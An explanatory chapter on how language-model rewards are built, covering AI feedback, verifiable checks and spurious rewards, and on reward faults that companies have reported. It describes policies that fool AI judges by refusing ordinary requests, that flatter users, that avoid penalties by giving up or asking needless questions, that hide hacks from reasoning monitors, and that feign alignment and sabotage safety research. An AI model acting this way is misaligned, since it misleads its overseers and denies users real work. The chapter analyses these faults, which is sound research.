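A language model can compare two answers in place of a person, which researchers call AI feedback. For some tasks, a program can check an answer directly, which gives a verifiable reward. Either way, each judgement costs a small fraction of what a person would charge. These rewards can still be wrong, but they tend to go wrong in different ways from rewards based on human judgements.

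### Principles in place of labels

Anthropic's early chat assistant often avoided sensitive subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Correcting this with human labels would have meant new instructions and another round of labelling. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles about harmlessness instead and had a language model apply them. One asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The method works as follows:

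1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke something harmful.
2. The model writes a critique of its answer based on a randomly chosen principle, then revises the answer. It does this four times.
3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them using a random principle.
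5. A reward model learns from these choices, and policy training continues as in RLHF.

In step 4, the label is the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option, so an uncertain choice counts for less. This worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The team had to limit them to between 40% and 60% because the policy otherwise learned to give more extreme answers.

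The method replaced human labels with AI labels only for harmlessness. Its reward model was trained on 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness made by an AI and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness made by people. The model that wrote and revised the first answers had also been trained on human comparisons.

Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. The test somewhat favoured the AI labels, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless, but had collected the human training labels before giving that instruction. Still, the mismatch illustrates a practical advantage of written principles. A developer can change the goal by editing a sentence and generating new labels.

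The policy could still overoptimise with too much training, scolding users or adding stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

### AI and human labels on the same tasks

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared human and AI labels under equal conditions, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on a language model's comparisons of the same answers. People then judged the resulting policies against a model trained only by imitation.

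| Measure | Imitation only | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the imitation model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the imitation model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answer rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons between a policy trained on AI labels and one trained on human labels, people preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time, so neither source of labels was clearly better. Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

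The AI labeller, a large version of Google's PaLM 2, agreed with human choices on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues note that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such pairs, but they tested the AI labeller only on pairs where the human labeller had been very confident, which are probably easier. On helpfulness, its highest agreement with human choices was 69%.

The labels didn't need to be very accurate. The smallest PaLM 2 model's labels matched human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, partly because the model tended to favour an answer based on its position in the prompt. The team reduced this bias by showing the model each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A policy trained on the small model's labels still beat the imitation model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the large labeller. Many of the small model's errors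 were probably random enough to average out.

The team also had the small model score answers from 1 to 10 during policy training, in place of a separate reward model. This worked better than training a reward model on the small model's comparisons, perhaps because a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. On the helpfulness task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy's answers to the imitation model's 66% of the time. This supports the premise that judging an answer can be easier than writing a good one.

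Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI comparison costs less than $0.01. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

### Whose judgement an AI judge carries

An AI judge's preferences come from its pretraining text, any later training on human examples or comparisons, and the people who write its instructions. Researchers at one company chose the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI* in what they call an ad hoc way. When they had the feedback model reason before choosing, they used a model trained on crowdworkers' comparisons, so some of the crowdworkers' tastes may have carried over into the new labels.

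In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe the target of training with an AI judge as a model's approximation of human values. The policy picks up the judge's blind spots as well as its knowledge. If both come from the same base model, they are also likely to make the same errors, so the policy may state a common misconception that the judge then scores as correct.

Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias", but people also have biases, such as favouring long, confident and agreeable answers. These biases vary somewhat from person to person, whereas a single model can repeat the same error across a thousand labels. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

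### Policies that fool the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before giving a score are harder to exploit. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning. The team then trained policies using the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

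Every policy overoptimised severely when trained against a judge that scored directly, without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the decline in gold-judge scores, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Policies trained against the reasoning judges appeared to do much better, because their gold-judge scores kept rising, with a steep increase after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

A policy built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had begun refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into treating the refusals as correct. The researchers read more than 100 of its answers, and all of them followed this pattern. Adding specific warnings to the gold judge's instructions didn't help.

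The same policy also got undeservedly high scores from a different judge, GPT-4.1, on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. It beat the reference model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Google's Gemini 2.5. The usual test for overoptimisation, which compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge, would not have detected this failure.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers also failed to predict how well policies trained against it would score. One judge that scored directly, using a list of criteria, reached an agreement score of 89.7, where 100 is perfect, and a reasoning judge reached 89.3. Policies trained against the direct judge ended with low gold scores, while those trained against the reasoning judge ended with high ones. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and without that step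 they led to ordinary overoptimisation. Judges trained on this reasoning may have copied the gold judge closely enough to share its weaknesses, so that the same answers earned undeserved high scores from both.

### Sending the likely mistakes to people

A compromise is to let a model label everything and have people check only the labels that are probably wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label all the pairs, then trained a reward model on those labels to find the likely errors. Labels were usually right when the reward model strongly agreed with them, but errors were common when it agreed weakly or disagreed.

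The method asks people to label pairs from this doubtful region and reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on Anthropic's comparisons. The method raised accuracy to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs, or roughly 10,000. On OpenAI's summary comparisons, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. The team then used direct preference optimisation to train policies on the different sets of labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' answers with those of an imitation model.

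| Labels used for training | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels alone gave no improvement on Anthropic's data, in contrast to Google's results. Repeating the procedure without new human labels also left the reward model at about GPT-4o's accuracy, so the human corrections were essential.

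However, the experiment took its "human" labels from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and the team altered them first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels that did not match its predictions, which were 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's. The altered labels served both as the human corrections and as the standard for measuring accuracy. They were probably easier for another reward model to predict than new human choices would be, and the team needed a human label for every pair to produce them. Checking doubtful labels is sensible, but the saving of more than 90% still needs to be tested with people correcting the labels.

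Simple rules can label some data without a person or a large model. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) labelled pairs of answers with rules such as choosing the longer answer or the one with fewer offensive words. On Anthropic's data, each rule matched the human choice only 52% to 60% of the time. Combining the rules improved reward models trained on few original labels, but helped less as the number of original labels grew. A rule that favours longer answers also builds a known human bias into the reward.

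### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far this can go in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models trained to reason at length before answering. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and used no demonstrations. Its reward had two equally weighted parts:

- An accuracy reward, for a final answer that matched the known one or for code that passed a set of tests.
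- A format reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made answers with above-average rewards more likely. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the policy produced about 5.3 million answers to roughly 208,000 different questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

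DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies exploit them during long training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have required more computing and complicated the process. A fixed check doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how unusual the reasoning behind it is.

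But a check rewards only what it tests. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, which didn't affect its reward. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek-R1 also had to handle writing and general questions, where a program can't check the answers. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by one of its own language models. That model compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear preference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. DeepSeek still used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward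 hacking.

That final stage raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, and DeepSeek had used the benchmark's prompt format when labelling its training pairs, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to AI judges. For tasks without a reliable reward, the company still relied on human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate. It names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

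### Training on one problem

With verifiable rewards, one correct answer can score any number of attempts, so training can need very few labels. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.8%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, raised it to 75.2%.

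The policy attempted the sail problem 1,024 times per training step. It was solving the problem almost every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps. By the end, its reasoning on the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, though its answers to test problems still made sense.

The researchers had trained on all 1,209 problems to help choose this one, but most of the other problems they tried also raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach to other subjects, reporting that one specially designed problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than larger datasets did.

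One problem can't teach a model algebra, geometry and probability, so the model must already have had most of that knowledge. The team tested how much the right answer contributed by changing the label for the sail problem. The given answer was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate.

| Label for the one problem | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| 12.8, the given answer | 74.8% | 17.5% |
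| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| 929725, a wrong answer the model practically never gave | 64.4% | 9.6% |

With 929725 as the label, the policy earned almost no reward, but its MATH500 score still rose by 28 points, nearly three quarters of the gain with the given answer. The training objective also contained a term that encourages varied output, which raised the score by 27 points on its own. Much of this improvement probably came from fixing the format, since the untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave a final answer. The researchers attribute much of the gain from training on all 1,209 problems to the same cause, although training on the sail problem also improved the model in ways beyond format.

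The right answer mattered more on AIME, the harder test, where the unreachable label produced only about a quarter of the gain that the given answer did. These shares are rough because AIME has 30 questions and the team reported the best score from each run.

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model from the same family, with rewards that contained little or no information about whether its answers were correct.

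| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| The right format | 13.8 points |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct. The researchers trace its effect to a step in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update, which tends to reinforce whatever the model already does most. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing computer code, without running it, and they do better on problems when they do this. Training raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to more than 90%, even with uninformative rewards. The same rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families, which don't tend to reason this way.

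The single-problem study supports the same conclusion. Training on one problem raised the MATH500 score of a three-billion-parameter Llama model by only 5 points, from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it to just 43.2%, so the small gain had more to do with the model than with a shortage of problems.

The two studies suggest that most of the gain on MATH500 came from abilities the Qwen models already had, and that training mainly made the models use them more consistently. A large gain from few labels may therefore not come mainly from the labels. If a random reward gives 21 of the 29 points, correct labels account for at most the other 8. A developer who tests a new reward only on Qwen models might credit it with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced. Correct answers still gave the best results in both studies and made a larger relative difference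 on AIME, so the studies don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary.

### Cost, coverage and typical faults

| Source of reward | Cost of a judgement | Tasks covered | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | $1 or more in 2026 | Anything people can judge | Favours answers that please or persuade people |
| AI feedback | Less than $0.01, plus the work of writing instructions | Anything a language model can judge | Repeats the judge's errors, and a policy can learn to mislead it |
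| Automatic checks | Close to nothing per attempt, plus the cost of problems, answers and tests | Mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results | Ignores everything the check leaves out |

Automatic checks cost little to run, but someone has to supply problems with reliable answers, and problems written by experts can cost more than the computing for training. DeepSeek used a language model to write many of its programming tests, then kept those that exposed errors in incorrect solutions.

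A check can also be correct about every final answer and still reward bad work. Wang and colleagues point out that a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a careful solution. In programming, a policy may pass the tests without solving the problem. More tests can close some loopholes, but a more capable policy can find others.

### What else a policy learns from exploiting its reward

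MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether exploiting tests affects a model's behaviour elsewhere (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where such cheating was possible.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, feigning agreement with its developers' aims and attempting to sabotage safety research. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with tools.

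Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the reward was unchanged and the model still cheated. What a policy learns from an exploit therefore seems to depend on whether the exploit breaks the rules the model was given. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training also worked. Because the researchers supplied the information about exploits and chose vulnerable tasks, the experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

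A policy might also learn to pursue its grader's approval whatever the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader more often.

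The result comes from one run of one model, and safety training might have changed it. If the tendency is general, making the check more accurate on the training tasks wouldn't necessarily remove it. A policy that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users whenever the grader rewards what the users want, so ordinary performance tests can't distinguish them.

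## Reward faults that AI companies have reported

AI companies have traced several faults in their own models to particular rewards. In most cases, staff noticed odd behaviour, looked for the cause and changed the training. The companies' reports are less rigorous than planned experiments, but they describe real training runs, including some for products with hundreds of millions of users.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

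In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the reward.

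OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users.

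OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as labellers do in laboratory studies, so the thumbs signal probably made the increase in sycophancy larger. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the weight, the primary signal keeps 80% and the candid answer scores 0.08 higher overall. If each new signal gets 20%, the primary signal drops to 60% and the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher.

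ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users gave OpenAI a great deal of human feedback, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, at almost no cost. But the users rating the responses were also the ones being flattered. If users like flattery, collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely. Adding the ratings therefore probably made the overall reward worse.

OpenAI's two explanations differ on how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The first describes them as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and the second as an additional reward signal in this update. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before.

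### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release.

| Check | How it works | What happened with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts test mathematics, programming, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly test for direct harm by malicious users | Included no specific test for sycophancy |
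| Expert testing | Staff talk to the model at length | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | A small share of users get the new model | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. The model had learned partly from users' approval, and OpenAI then used users' approval to help judge whether the training had worked. Most of the language-model experiments share this weakness.

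The expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, but the testers didn't name it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against good test results. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and users' reactions had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

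OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' judgement and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. These changes add checks that don't depend on whether the average user is pleased.

The company also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help if people tire of flattery, but it still rewards what users like. In earlier experiments, people were more willing to return to sycophantic models, so long-term satisfaction may also be somewhat biased towards flattery.

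OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It didn't report training the same model without the thumbs signal, a comparison that would have shown how much of the flattery came from that signal rather than from the other changes.

### Loopholes in feedback from users' behaviour

A developer can also watch what users do instead of asking what they like. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training cycle, which takes about five hours, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards and updates the model, then releases the new version if tests show no serious decline. The data is therefore almost entirely on-policy, which was very helpful in earlier experiments.

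In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned two ways to avoid low rewards.

The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Training therefore discouraged failed attempts with valid calls but not invalid calls, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls as negative examples.

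The second fault was harder to recognise. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing none. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped it from asking more and more. Staff monitoring the model saw the rate of edits falling steeply and changed the reward.

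In both cases, the fault was in how Cursor turned users' reactions into a score. More data from the same users would not have fixed either fault, because Cursor would still have discarded the same kind of examples and the score would still not have penalized the model for leaving code unwritten.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas users with work to finish will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But the reward may well not capture that, because users are a useful check on faults that get in their way but a poor one on faults they enjoy. Programmers have good reason to object when a model asks questions instead of writing code, while ChatGPT's users had much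 less reason to object to compliments.

Cursor has also had trouble with automatic checks. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it, with the program's tests determining the reward. Cursor reports that creating tasks at this scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. Checking each task for shortcuts becomes harder as a developer generates more of them automatically.

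### Where the goblins came from

A reward can also promote a habit that its designers never considered. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the creatures in metaphors, a habit that seemed harmless at first but grew with later versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

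ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. "Nerdy" answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They had nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as ChatGPT's other answers.

Part of this difference came from the instructions, which asked for playful language. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher.

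OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. OpenAI thinks this happened because rewarding answers that contained goblins led the model to write more such answers, some of which became examples for further training by imitation. The company found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

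Removing the reward didn't immediately end the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, not to mention them.

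The comparison during training is the most convincing evidence here because it covers the habit both where the reward applied and where it didn't. The drop in mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality is weaker evidence. Two thirds of the mentions had come from answers given with that personality, so retiring it would have reduced the total whether or not the reward had caused them.

Mentions of goblins matter little, but a preference for overconfident claims could spread from one setting to others in the same way, and those claims could be much harder to count. Researchers noticed the spread of lists in the ensemble experiments because they were looking for side effects. OpenAI needed several model versions to find the cause of the goblin mentions, even though its staff and users could see them.

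### Training on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer affected the reward. If a reward penalises shortcuts that the reasoning reveals, a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

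Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 2 points. If the grader detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model writes about, those shortcuts earn an average of −0.8 points. If it detects only 30% of the shortcuts that the model doesn't mention, those earn an average of +0.4. Training then favours unmentioned shortcuts over both mentioned ones and honest failures.

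The results that Google reports fit this pattern.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide, hacking rose by about a quarter during the run, though judging by the model's reasoning alone would have suggested that it fell by more than half. On that assumption, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. For every 100 hacks at the start, of which 11 were silent, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent.

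Google also found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that this training caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

The fault lay in the reward signal, not the human comparisons, so it would have occurred even if the labellers had been perfectly accurate. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Developers read a model's reasoning to detect cheating, and this kind of training makes the reasoning less informative.

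### How often such faults occur

These accounts show that reward faults occur in real training runs and that, with ChatGPT and Composer, they reached the public. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because companies choose which faults to disclose and can disclose only those they have found. Conspicuous faults are probably overrepresented, since users could see the flattery and the goblins for themselves.

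The causes of these faults are also less certain than in an experiment. Companies rarely retrain a large model just to find out which change was responsible, and they often fix several things at once. Google's second run comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it was a small model run, not a product.

After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It said it was working to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. This suggests that Anthropic considers faulty rewards part of the problem, but it did not link the break-ins to a particular reward.

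OpenAI has measured how often some faults occur after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. One category was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team found that this method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

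For GPT-5.4, however, the method underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, even though OpenAI already knew about the fault and the test was built from real conversations. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or about one reply in 2,800. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

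Cheating may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But less cheating wouldn't mean that reward faults in general had become rarer, because a model that stops cheating can still flatter its users.
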